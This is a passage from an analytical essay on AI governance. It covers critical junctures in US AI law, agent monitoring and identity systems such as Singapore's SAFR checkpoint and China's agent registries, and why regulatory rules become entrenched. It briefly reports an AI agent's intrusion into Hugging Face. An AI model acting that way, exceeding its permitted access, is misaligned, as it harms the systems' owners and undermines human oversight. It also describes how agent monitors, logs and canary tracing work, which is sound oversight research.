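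| **Did anyone make a binding choice?** | No. | Yes. California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws. | Yes, but mainly in the AI Act of 2024. |
| **Did the choice close off alternatives?** | No. The main bills could return in 2027. | Hardly. New York rewrote its act, and Congress could suspend enforcement. | Partly. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules but kept them. |

### The case that a juncture is under way

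The permissive conditions were clearly present in Washington. Trump had revoked his predecessor's 2023 executive order on AI, and Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, so a new federal regime had few existing rules to work around. The incidents then made control of AI agents an urgent issue, and heads of leading companies called for slower development. Trump dismissed the warnings but hosted the signing of a safety accord within weeks. He still opposed regulation, but he evidently thought that doing nothing was no longer enough.

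Individual choices also seem to have mattered more than usual. Hawley and Kennedy were sponsoring safety bills, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was drafting an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If Trump had backed one of these bills in September, it could plausibly have passed. Nobody can prove this, but Capoccia and Kelemen recommend this kind of counterfactual, provided that the alternative was available to the decision-makers. In this case, the bills already existed or were being drafted, and several senators in Trump's party wanted to act.

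The states offer firmer evidence because they have enacted laws that could have lasting effects. New York's oversight office is registering developers, and California has a legal framework for certifying evaluators. If other states copy these arrangements, or Congress writes them into federal law, historians may date the juncture from the moratorium vote, which kept that possibility open.

### The case for a near miss

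Both before the incidents and after the Accord, US developers wrote their own safety frameworks and answered to a few state laws. The federal government considered testing programmes, shutdown powers and mandatory kill switches, but chose promises it cannot enforce. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the Accord as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". If public attention fades before Congress passes a bill, Sacks's view will prevail by default.

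A severe shock does not always lead to a juncture. Collier and Munck note that even the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the political changes that Collier and Collier studied in Latin America. They also warn against confusing a shock with the new institutions that may follow it. An agent's intrusion into Hugging Face is a shock. A law passed in response would be part of a juncture, but no such federal law exists.

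A failed reform could still have lasting effects. Companies will spend 2027 building teams and audit procedures around the Accord, and Congress may then find it easier to adopt those procedures than to write its own. Senator Thom Tillis has already suggested that industry should design the rules first and that Congress could put some of them into law. If Congress did adopt the companies' procedures, self-regulation would survive partly because of the choice made in September 2026, and the period would have been a critical juncture even though Congress passed no AI safety bill at the time.

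Both readings assume that the choices of these two years mattered. Capoccia and Kelemen also describe tipping points, at which a slowly growing cause passes a threshold. More capable agents may cause more incidents each year and make a federal law steadily more likely, whoever controls Congress, in which case no single month would be critical. This plausibly explains why a law would exist, but it explains the law's details much less well. For example, rising capabilities might force Congress to require incident reports without determining whether companies get 72 hours or 15 days to file them. Those details are also the most likely to become outdated as the technology changes.

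It is too early to call the period a near miss for Congress, because the main proposals can return in January under leaders who may be more willing to hold votes on them. The states are stronger candidates for a critical juncture because they had real alternatives and made binding choices, but their laws are too new to have left a legacy.

### Whether anyone can recognise a juncture at the time

On 11 September 2001, the political scientist Sidney Tarrow told David Collier that the world had changed. Tarrow (2017) later argued in *The World Changed Today!* that he could not have known this at the time. The terrorist attacks changed American institutions partly through small steps that nobody foresaw. For example, the state secrets doctrine, a rule for protecting national security information in court, spread into disputes over patents and employment. Researchers could identify the attacks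 as a critical juncture only by tracing such steps afterwards.

Even decades may not be enough time to tell whether a period was a critical juncture. Kenneth Roberts argued in 2014 that the Latin American market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s were one for party systems, but Collier and Munck report that two other scholars still considered that judgement premature. By that standard, nobody can say in December 2026 whether the AI laws of the past two years will have a lasting legacy.

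Callen and colleagues think that researchers can identify one part of a critical juncture as it happens. If many futures are possible, people's expectations about future institutions should vary widely, and a survey can measure that variation. They tried this method in Afghanistan during the war between the Taliban and the republic. They study the basic rules of political power rather than ordinary public policy, but a researcher could adapt the survey by asking legislators, company lawyers and auditors which AI rules they expect to be in force in 2030. Share prices are a poor substitute for such a survey. Smith links a $2.5 trillion fall in technology stocks to the midterms, which suggests that investors changed their expectations but does not show how much they disagreed.

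*Detecting Critical Junctures as They Unfold* (Callen, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model trained to find signs of institutional uncertainty in the *Times* of London's archive of nearly 12 million articles from 1800 to 2019. The measure also picks up periods of high uncertainty that ended without formal change. It suggests that uncertainty about institutions in Britain and the United States is now as high as in the early 1940s. However, this finding concerns institutions in general, and a country's rules on incident reporting can stay unchanged during turmoil.

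Only hindsight can show how long the legacy lasts. In Capoccia and Kelemen's example, a juncture lasting a decade is followed by an outcome a century later, a ratio of one to ten. They do not present this as a minimum, but applying it to the seventeen months between the moratorium vote and December 2026 would mean waiting until about 2041. Few rules are secure for that long. A rule with a 95% chance of surviving each year, independently of the other years, would have about a 49% chance of surviving fourteen years (0.95^14).

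A partial test will be possible much sooner, because people's choices should have less effect once a critical juncture has ended. Suppose an agent causes an incident in 2029 as serious as the one at Hugging Face. If state legislatures then reconsider who should audit AI developers and who can shut a model down, the juncture has not ended. If they only adjust deadlines and fines within the laws of 2025 and 2026, those laws have probably begun to limit what legislators are willing to consider.

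## Monitoring systems that are costly to replace

The technical systems that monitor AI agents are harder to change than a reporting deadline, which a legislature can change by amending one number. Companies have to buy, install and connect these systems, and other companies then build their own systems around them. In 2026, governments and companies in several countries were still designing them, so most of the cost of replacing them had not yet built up.

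### How a checkpoint handles an agent's action

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer without retraining drivers. The basic part is the agent identifier, a unique code for one running copy of an agent that works for one user. The identifier can carry certificates (stating which tools the agent may use, for example) and a link to the person or company responsible for it. A trusted intermediary could keep that name private and release it for a legal claim. If an agent splits a harmful task among several sub-agents, an investigator can use their identifiers to trace the task back to the first agent. The access tokens that let software into a user's account cannot be used this way, because each token works for only one service.

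*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an earlier paper led by Chan, combined identifiers with real-time monitoring and activity logs. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a detailed design of this kind with banks and technology companies. The design, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and the resulting action. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes its four components.

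Suppose a bank's agent is about to pay a supplier $50,000. It first states what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The checkpoint checks the agent's identity against a registry, then retrieves the bank's rules for such payments from a controls repository. A "disposition engine" applies the rules and either blocks the payment, refers it to a person, allows it, or allows it but flags it for monitoring. An audit log records the decision, and the bank cannot alter past entries without leaving a trace.

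A bank can build SAFR into each agent or install a gateway that intercepts requests from its existing agents, according to Fintech News Singapore. The gateway should be easier to replace, because the bank could swap it without rebuilding the agents. SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain. But Mastercard, Visa and the Singaporean bank OCBC have already contributed examples of its use, so some firms may invest in it before MAS decides whether to require anything similar.

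### Rival protocols and registries

Agents also need protocols, which are shared rules for making and answering requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects agents to tools, and Google's A2A protocol connects agents to each other.

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents that backs a domestic interconnection protocol. The policy, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates in full, also tells officials to explore registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and hold information about their developers and certifications. It calls for traceable records of what agents do in important settings, possibly using blockchains. In sensitive sectors, regulators would decide where agents may operate and could require filings, tests and recalls.

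Technical standards followed within about two months. More than 70 companies and other organisations helped write them, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026). Under these standards, a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it an identity code and issues credentials, which the provider can later suspend or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The ministry acknowledges MCP and A2A but says they do not fully meet the industry's needs. The "Z" in the standards' number, GB/Z 185-2026, indicates that they are guidance.

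The United States has taken a less centralised approach. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, published in February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns of a "fragmented ecosystem" and promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent identity. A related project would show companies how to apply their existing identity and access systems to agents. NIST's frameworks are not binding, but the law firm Pillsbury notes that they often influence what supervisors expect and what customers demand. Reusing existing systems would save companies the cost of a second one, but it would also tie agents to methods designed for employees and ordinary software.

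Some of these choices are being made before the risks are well understood. Nannini and colleagues report that working drafts of Europe's AI cybersecurity standard did not yet reflect the main classifications of attacks on agents, which appeared too late for the drafters. A company that builds to the first version of the standard may therefore have to pay for changes soon afterwards.

Agents can be traced without a registry. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive content, called a canary, where a suspect agent will process it, so that the company supplying the agent can identify the owner. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and a more elaborate kind withstood attempts to remove or reword them. The method needs the suppliers' cooperation, but it does not require every agent to register in advance. If governments build registries first,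 however, it will have to compete with systems that companies have already paid for.

### Sunk cost and dependence on other users

A sunk cost is money that the spender cannot recover. If a company has spent 10 million on a logging system, that spending is not in itself a reason to keep it, because the money is gone either way. But the spending has produced a working system that now costs only its upkeep, while a replacement is worth buying only if its benefits justify its full price.

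Some parts of a monitoring system are also harder to replace because they depend much more than others on being widely adopted. Chan and colleagues observe that a tool for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions is useful even if few others adopt it, whereas an identifier is useful only if others recognise it. A bank can therefore replace its approval screen whenever it likes, but to replace its agents' identifiers it would have to persuade other banks, websites and suppliers to accept the new ones. This is the increasing-returns process that Arthur described. Some companies may try to strengthen it. For instance, a dominant company could gain by refusing to recognise identifiers from its competitors' systems.

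The law can also make monitoring systems harder to replace. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, suggests that governments could reduce fines or liability for companies that follow standards on identifiers, monitoring and logs. This would speed up adoption, but if the standard named a particular format, a company that moved to a better one might lose its protection until officials approved the change.

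### When a better system is not worth installing

Suppose a new logging system would cost a company 4 million to install and save it 1 million a year. The company discounts future money at 10% a year, so 1 million received a year from now is worth 1/1.1 = 0.91 million today. If the saving lasted forever, it would be worth 1/0.10 = 10 million today, and the company should switch.

If the new system will be obsolete in three years, the saving is worth much less: 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ = 2.49 million. The company would lose about 1.5 million by switching, even though the new system is better in each of those years.

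| How long the replacement lasts | Value of the savings today (millions) | Gain or loss after paying 4 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.49 | −1.51 |
| 5 years | 3.79 | −0.21 |
| 6 years | 4.36 | +0.36 |
| 10 years | 6.14 | +2.14 |
| For ever | 10.00 | +6.00 |

The replacement has to last about five and a half years to pay for itself. Fast technical change can therefore keep an old system in use, because it shortens the useful life of any replacement. But rapid change may also make the old system less effective, which would increase the annual saving from replacing it. If that saving rose above 1.61 million, even a replacement that lasted three years would be worthwhile.

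The company may also leave out of its calculation other people who would benefit from better monitoring. Suppose the new logs would prevent another 1 million a year in losses to the company's customers, for which it is not liable. Over three years, the total benefit would be 4.97 million, more than the cost of installation. The company would still keep the old system, so a regulator could justify requiring the change. Without the benefit to customers, replacing the system for three years would cost more than it saved, and the company would be right to keep the old one.

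### Why uncertainty makes people wait

The discussion so far assumes that the company knows how long the replacement will last. Avinash Dixit's "Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty" (1989) explains why uncertainty can make people even slower to change. Dixit modelled a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. If the firm expected the current price to last, it would enter once the price covered its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry. Under uncertainty, it waits for a higher price, because a fall soon after entry would leave it with a cost it cannot recover. Once in the market, it also tolerates larger losses before leaving, because the price might rise again.

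The firm continues whatever it was already doing while the price is between the two triggers. Dixit called this hysteresis, and found that the range could be wide even when the sunk costs were small. Two identical firms facing the same price may behave differently because one entered when prices were high and the other never entered.

The logging example can show the value of waiting. Suppose there is an even chance that the industry will abandon the new format after one year, ending the saving of 1 million a year. Otherwise, the saving continues forever. In present value, the expected saving from switching now is 0.91 million in the first year plus half of 10/1.1 million in later years, or 5.45 million in total. Subtracting the installation cost leaves an expected gain of 1.45 million, so the switch seems worthwhile.

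But the company could wait a year and install the system only if the format survives. It would then have a 50% chance of paying 4 million for savings worth 10 million. That prospect is worth 0.5 × 6/1.1 = 2.73 million today, so waiting is the better choice, although switching at once would also have been profitable on average. If another promising but equally uncertain format appears every year, the company may keep waiting for a long time. It will have less reason to wait once the technology stabilizes.

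Hysteresis can also keep a monitoring system in place after the danger it was built for has faded. Switching the system off would save its running costs, but reinstalling it would be expensive if the danger returned. A company might therefore keep a monitor that it would not install today.

### Interception built into the telephone network

American telephone companies have operated a monitoring system of this kind for three decades. Police once tapped a telephone by connecting equipment to a suspect's line, but digital switches and mobile phones made this harder. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to design their networks so that they could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to an agency with legal authority. The act also authorised $500 million for changes to existing equipment. The industry published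 a technical standard in 1997, and regulators later moved the main compliance deadline from 1998 to 2000.

The act exempted "information services", which included much of the internet. As calls moved online, the Justice Department and the FBI asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to extend the act. In 2005 the FCC applied it to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary telephones. It relied on a clause covering services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one in 2006. That year, Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and other security researchers warned that building interception into internet calling would introduce serious security risks.

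In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to China had broken into several US carriers and might have reached the systems used for court-authorised wiretaps. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed in November that the hackers had stolen call records, copied some information subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. The hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, so the interception law was not to blame for all of this. In December, CISA advised likely targets to use end-to-end encrypted messages, which carriers cannot read.

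Congress did not repeal the interception duty. In January 2025, the FCC ruled that the 1994 act also required carriers to secure their networks against intruders, but it withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership. The two sides disagreed about how to protect the networks, but both left the duty in place.

Carriers replaced much of their 1990s technology and built interception into the new networks because the law required it, so the cost of the original equipment cannot explain why interception lasted. Police also still wanted wiretaps, so the rule may have lasted because it continued to serve its purpose rather than because it was entrenched. The history does show that a monitoring requirement can outlast the equipment used to meet it, and that a serious security failure may not end it. Agent logs could create a similar security risk. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could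 use leaked records of agents' activity to find valuable targets.

### Cheap code and expensive coordination

AI now writes much of the world's new software, which seems to undermine the argument that switching costs will keep early monitoring systems in place. If an AI agent can rebuild a logging system in days, a company can replace it as soon as a better design appears.

This objection is persuasive for systems that a single company controls, such as SAFR's gateway. Its strength depends on how much of the switching cost is for writing software. In the earlier example, the replacement cost 4 million and the savings over three years were worth 2.49 million. If writing software made up half of the cost and AI made that part free, the remaining 2 million would be less than the savings, and the company would switch. If it made up only a quarter, the company would still have to spend 3 million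 on testing, retraining staff, moving old records and getting approval from auditors and business partners, so it would keep the old system.

In internet routing, code was not the main obstacle to change. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to tell each other which routes they can offer, but the protocol has no built-in way to check these claims. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally sent out false routing information that took the site down worldwide. Engineers have since developed ways to verify routes, but Chan and colleagues cite research showing that adoption has been slow. A network that moves away from a common protocol may lose traffic, and it gets the full benefit only when enough others have moved too.

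AI could also make coordination easier. Chan and colleagues describe a protocol that lets agents negotiate a data format in ordinary language instead of agreeing on one in advance. AI could translate old logs into a new format, too. This makes log formats less likely to become locked in than railway gauges or keyboards, although a translator cannot recover information that nobody recorded, such as who approved a payment. Easy translation may even keep an old format in use longer by letting newer systems work with it.

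Identity is harder to translate between systems because it depends on trust. A bank that receives an agent's credential has to believe that the issuer checked who owns the agent, and better software gives it no reason to believe this. Replacing a registry therefore means persuading everyone who relies on its credentials to trust a new issuer.

A few powerful organisations can speed up such a change. Browser makers pushed websites towards encrypted connections by warning visitors about sites without them, and the largest AI developers or payment companies could refuse to deal with agents that used an outdated identifier. China's registration providers could issue new identity codes to every agent they have registered and revoke the old ones. Centralisation would then make the registry easier to replace, if the organisations running it wanted to replace it.

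## Groups that gain from keeping the rules

A company that replaces its own monitoring system pays for the change itself, but when a legislature repeals a rule, much of the loss falls on people outside the legislature, such as the auditors who check compliance and the officials who enforce it. These people may fight to keep the rule after it stops serving its purpose, and they are often better organised than those who would benefit from repeal.

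### Small groups with a lot at stake

Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose an audit rule for AI agents costs each of a million customers $5 a year and earns each of fifty audit firms $60,000 a year in profit. The customers lose $5 million and the firms gain $3 million, so the rule wastes $2 million a year unless it also prevents harm. Yet few customers would spend an afternoon lobbying to save $5, and each can hope someone else will do it. An audit firm has good reason to spend part of its $60,000 on a trade association.

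*Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes Olson's view that the weight of the interest groups on each side predicts a political outcome better than opinion polls do. A group's weight depends on how many votes it can deliver, how much public sympathy and money it has, and where its voters live. AI auditors are still weak by most of these measures because there are few of them.

George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves, since the state can keep their competitors out. Pierson emphasises policy feedback, through which a rule can create defenders who did not exist when the legislature voted. For example, a rule that requires audits gives auditors paid work, and they then have both the money and the motive to protect the rule.

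### The transitional gains trap

Some groups defend a rule that no longer makes them better off than anyone else. Tullock (1975) argued in *The Transitional Gains Trap* that a government programme often enriches only its first beneficiaries, because later entrants have to pay for the advantage.

Taxi licences are the standard example. Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, which adds $10,000 a year to the income from each licence. If investors want a 10% return, a licence will sell for $100,000. The first holder, who got it free, can sell it and keep the whole gain. The buyer earns only an ordinary 10% return, but would lose the full $100,000 if the city abolished the limit. *Is Tullock Correct about Sunday Closing Laws?* (Moorhouse, 1984) quotes Tullock as writing that later holders "usually will be injured by cancellation of the original gift".

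In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, the economist John Kay (2004) considers the damage from such schemes irreversible. He argues that even a gradual phase-out would fail, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. He admires a plan in Dublin to give established operators new licences that they could sell to newcomers. But an Irish court struck it down in 2000, and within weeks the government removed the limit on taxi numbers, despite the operators' losses. In American cities, Uber and similar companies bypassed the licensing rules, and the market for taxi licences had nearly collapsed by 2015, according to Living Economics. The trap makes repeal painful, but a court or a new technology can still end the privilege.

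AI auditors could fall into the same trap. If a scarce licence brought an audit firm an extra $2 million a year in profit, a buyer might pay $20 million more for the firm, and would then have $20 million to lose from repeal. If any competent firm could get a licence, competition would remove the extra profit and firms would have much less to lose from repeal.

### A repeal that fails although most firms would gain

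Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that a harmful rule can survive simply because some people do not know whether they would gain or lose from its removal, even if no group is better organised than another.

Suppose a legislature will repeal an audit rule for AI agents if most of the 100 firms covered by the rule agree. Forty firms know they would each gain 1 from repeal. The other 60 don't know whether their customers would trust them without an audit or demand their own, more expensive inspections. They know only that 20 of them would each gain 1 and 40 would each lose 1. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose 1/3 on average, because (20 × 1 − 40 × 1)/60 = −1/3.

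| Firms | What each expects | Vote on repeal | What each would actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40 that know they would gain** | +1 | For | +1 |
| **20 that would gain but do not know it** | −1/3 | Against | +1 |
| **40 that would lose but do not know it** | −1/3 | Against | −1 |

Repeal fails by 60 votes to 40, even though it would have left 60 firms better off, with a net gain of 60 − 40 = 20. The firms are rational and not unusually cautious, and none has sunk any money into the rule.

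Uncertainty can also lead firms to approve a repeal that most of them will regret. Suppose 10 firms know they would each gain 9. Of the other 90, 20 would each gain 9 and 70 would each lose 2, but none knows which group it is in. Each of the 90 expects to gain (180 − 140)/90 = 0.44, so all 100 vote for repeal. Afterwards the 70 losers know who they are and can vote to bring the rule back. But when firms reject a repeal, none learns how it would have fared, so they have no reason to change their votes. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the existing arrangement.

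Ciccone disputes that conclusion in a reply also titled *Resistance to Reform*. People adapt to a reform once it is in place. A firm that lost from the repeal may have since closed its compliance department, and it might now vote against restoring the rule to avoid rebuilding the department. Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where businesses opposed trade reform and later became its firmest defenders. They attribute this to uncertainty about who would benefit, but adaptation would produce the same pattern.

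Compensation would solve the problem in the first example. If each of the 60 winners paid 2/3 into a fund, the fund would hold 40, enough to repay every loser in full. The uncertain firms would then expect to gain 1/9 each, and all 100 would vote for repeal, provided they trusted the legislature to make the payments. Alternatively, one state could repeal its rule first, so that firms elsewhere could see who loses. Under a single federal rule, firms would not have that evidence.

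### Who would defend the rules on AI agents

Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, is the clearest example of a potential verifier that lobbied for verification. The original bill would have given developers a defence against injury lawsuits if a private body had certified their AI. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified to do this and named itself as one of them, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Business groups and plaintiffs' lawyers opposed the bill. The version that Governor Newsom signed sets up a voluntary system of independent assessments, according to Jerry McNerney's office. Fathom has no shareholders, is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations, but it would still gain work and influence from a law built around its own idea.

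Other specialists have asked for more scrutiny. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the FRONTIER Act but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. Germer (2026) called for records made at the time of each event and for truly independent verification in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an article in the accounting trade press. Accountants could sell both services. Vendors of monitoring software would benefit too, but Trahan's office quotes none of them as supporters.

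Large developers have changed their positions quickly. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed exempting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. By September 2026, its head of global affairs was calling for mandatory national rules and endorsing SB 813 and AB 1405, the California law on AI auditors (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The endorsement shows little about OpenAI's influence, because the legislature had already passed both bills and Newsom signed them the same day, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A week later, OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require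 independent audits of AI models*.

Anthropic moved earlier. In 2024 it expected third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted to experiment first. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it would have preferred a federal law (Anthropic, 2025). By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that failed mandatory tests, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes this change.

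Agency staff would have jobs and budgets to protect. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the FRONTIER Act would create a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Officials cannot lobby as freely as companies can, but legislators ask them for advice. New York's office is small and not yet a powerful interest.

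Safety organisations support rules to reduce the risks from AI, as Encode and the Secure AI Project did when they co-sponsored SB 53. They should be willing to give up a rule that no longer reduces those risks, whereas an auditor would lose income if the rule were repealed. But even a sincere organisation may find it hard to abandon a law it spent years promoting, especially if the best evidence about that law comes from the auditors.

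### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give private verifiers a much stronger position than SB 813, because the largest developers would have to hire them. The requirement would cover developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would assess whether the developer's safety measures were adequate and report to the developer and the government at least every six months.

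The bill would require organisations applying to be IVOs to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, disclose their funding and audit their own leadership and staff. But each developer would choose its own IVO. King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to improve quality, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent verifier. A developer might also want a lenient one, but King answers that an IVO that did biased or shoddy work would lose its licence.

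The Commerce Department would also have to revoke a licence if new technology made the IVO's methods obsolete. This goes further than the original SB 813, which allowed but did not require California's attorney general to revoke a licence on similar grounds. Applicants would have to explain in advance how they would keep their methods up to date. Fathom sees this as the bill's main strength, because the bill does not fix one testing method in law.

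However, the provision deals only with outdated methods. If automatic monitoring made outside verification unnecessary by 2036, the largest developers would still have to hire an IVO, even if every IVO used modern methods. For the bill's annual reports on the IVO market, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would count the licensed IVOs and examine their capacity, their independence and any barriers to entry, but the bill does not require it to assess whether verification is still worthwhile.

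Revocation is also a weaker threat if there are few IVOs. Developers need an IVO to comply, so officials might hesitate to close one of only two or three. Similarly, American prosecutors settled with KPMG in 2005 over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to trial, partly because a conviction could have left only three large audit firms.

The bill would also give licensed IVOs a reason to oppose its repeal, because it would limit their legal liability. If a model an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue it only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of such misconduct. Repeal would end this protection and the guaranteed demand for IVOs' services.

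The first IVOs may also shape what counts as verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* finds that the third-party audits OpenAI calls for in its policy proposals depend on methods that do not yet exist. Whoever invents those methods will have an interest in keeping them in use, as will the auditors that companies are now hiring under the White House Accord.

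### How credit ratings spread through the law

When a government gives private assessors an official role, that role can spread. This happened with credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold against their bonds. The rule served only that purpose, but it gave other regulators a convenient list of approved agencies. Over the next three decades, Congress and regulators wrote the same category into rules for mortgage securities, money-market funds, banks and insurers.

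The arrangement had two weaknesses that could also affect IVOs. Companies chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and regulators recognised very few agencies. In 2006, Congress opened the system to more competitors and told the SEC to report every year on competition and conflicts of interest. These reports, which resemble those the FRONTIER Act would require, came too late to prevent the agencies from giving high ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

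In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings. The SEC took until the end of 2013 to remove ratings from its original capital rule, and until 2015 to remove them from its rule on money-market funds. Moody's supported taking ratings out of regulation, and the rating agencies were not the main obstacle. The money-market funds' trade association had opposed the change because its members used the ratings. People who must follow a rule can therefore come to defend it, if complying has become a convenient habit.

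Another part of the 2010 act showed how much markets depended on the agencies. It increased the agencies' legal liability for ratings that companies included in offering documents. The agencies refused to let companies include their ratings, but SEC rules required ratings in many offerings of asset-backed securities. Sales of these securities stalled, and within days the SEC suspended its requirement.

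Congress eventually removed most of the official references, so the rule was not permanent. But the three largest agencies still issue over 90% of ratings, because investors and private contracts continue to rely on them. Some of that demand reflects useful work, and some may reflect habits that the old rules created. An IVO's licence would be easier to remove if it served only the FRONTIER Act, and much harder if insurers, government buyers and other laws also began to require an IVO's approval.

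### When opponents become defenders

Powerful AI companies have often opposed binding rules, which is a serious objection to the idea that interest groups will entrench them. Two industry groups opposed SB 53 in 2025, and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Technology trade associations also opposed SB 813 in 2026. Regulation can also end when an industry wants to keep it. Congress deregulated US airlines in 1978 even though most of the large ones opposed the change.

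A company may oppose a rule before it passes and defend it afterwards, even if its estimates of the costs and benefits stay the same. Suppose a rule would cost a large developer 60 million to prepare for and 10 million a year after that, and would protect it from 15 million a year in lost sales by slowing its rivals. At a discount rate of 10%, the net benefit of 5 million a year is worth 50 million today. The developer opposes the rule because it would lose 10 million overall. Once it has spent the 60 million, repeal would cost it 50 million, so it defends the rule.

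A company that has already paid the set-up cost for its own reasons may support the rule from the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes this argument about OpenAI, pointing out that large laboratories already do everything the company wants the law to require, while a smaller firm might have to build a new department. Callander warns that early companies may also lobby for standards that favour their own technology, which would push later companies to copy it.

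This explanation fits the FRONTIER Act less well. OpenAI wants the rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and the bill's verification duty would exempt small firms. King notes that a laboratory could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the duty if it had little revenue. The largest developers would then be bound by a duty that some of their rivals escaped, which would give them a reason to want it widened or repealed.

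Developers might also defend the act because it would block some state rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that companies have asked for one federal transparency rule instead of several state ones. The act would prevent states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting, according to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If complying with the act cost a developer $10 million a year and the state rules it prevented would have cost $15 million, the developer would oppose repeal even if the federal audits had become useless.

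Developers may also change sides because they become more worried. OpenAI attributed its new support for some of the California bills to a recent jump in AI capabilities, and its position changed during a summer of serious incidents. Developers do not all agree, either. Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal for independent assessments every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

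Developers' motives for supporting verification would be easier to judge if someone built an automated check that worked as well as an IVO's assessment and cost almost nothing. Developers that supported verification for safety's sake should welcome the check, but any that valued the cost to their competitors, or the protection from state laws, would have reason to insist on keeping the IVOs.

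## Thresholds and definitions that outlast their reasons

A rule can also survive without anyone defending it. If a law applies to AI models trained with more than a certain number of operations, that number stays in the statute until enough people agree on a different one. Meanwhile the technology changes, so the same threshold covers a different set of models each year.

### Why the wording stays put

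In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Change generally gets harder as there are more veto players and their preferences move further apart.

Suppose a state law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and changing that threshold requires the agreement of the assembly, the senate and the governor. The assembly wants 10^25, the senate 10^26 and the governor 10^27, and each prefers thresholds closer to its own, measured in powers of ten. No change can pass, because the governor would reject any lower threshold and the assembly would reject any higher one. Removing the senate's veto would make no difference, because its preferred threshold lies between the other two.

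If training then becomes ten times more efficient, all three may want a threshold ten times lower. Their favourites become 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, and the law still cannot change, because the governor now prefers the existing threshold of 10^26 to any other. After a hundredfold gain, the governor wants 10^25 and will accept anything between 10^24 and 10^26. An amendment can then pass, but the assembly, which wants 10^23, cannot get a threshold below 10^24.

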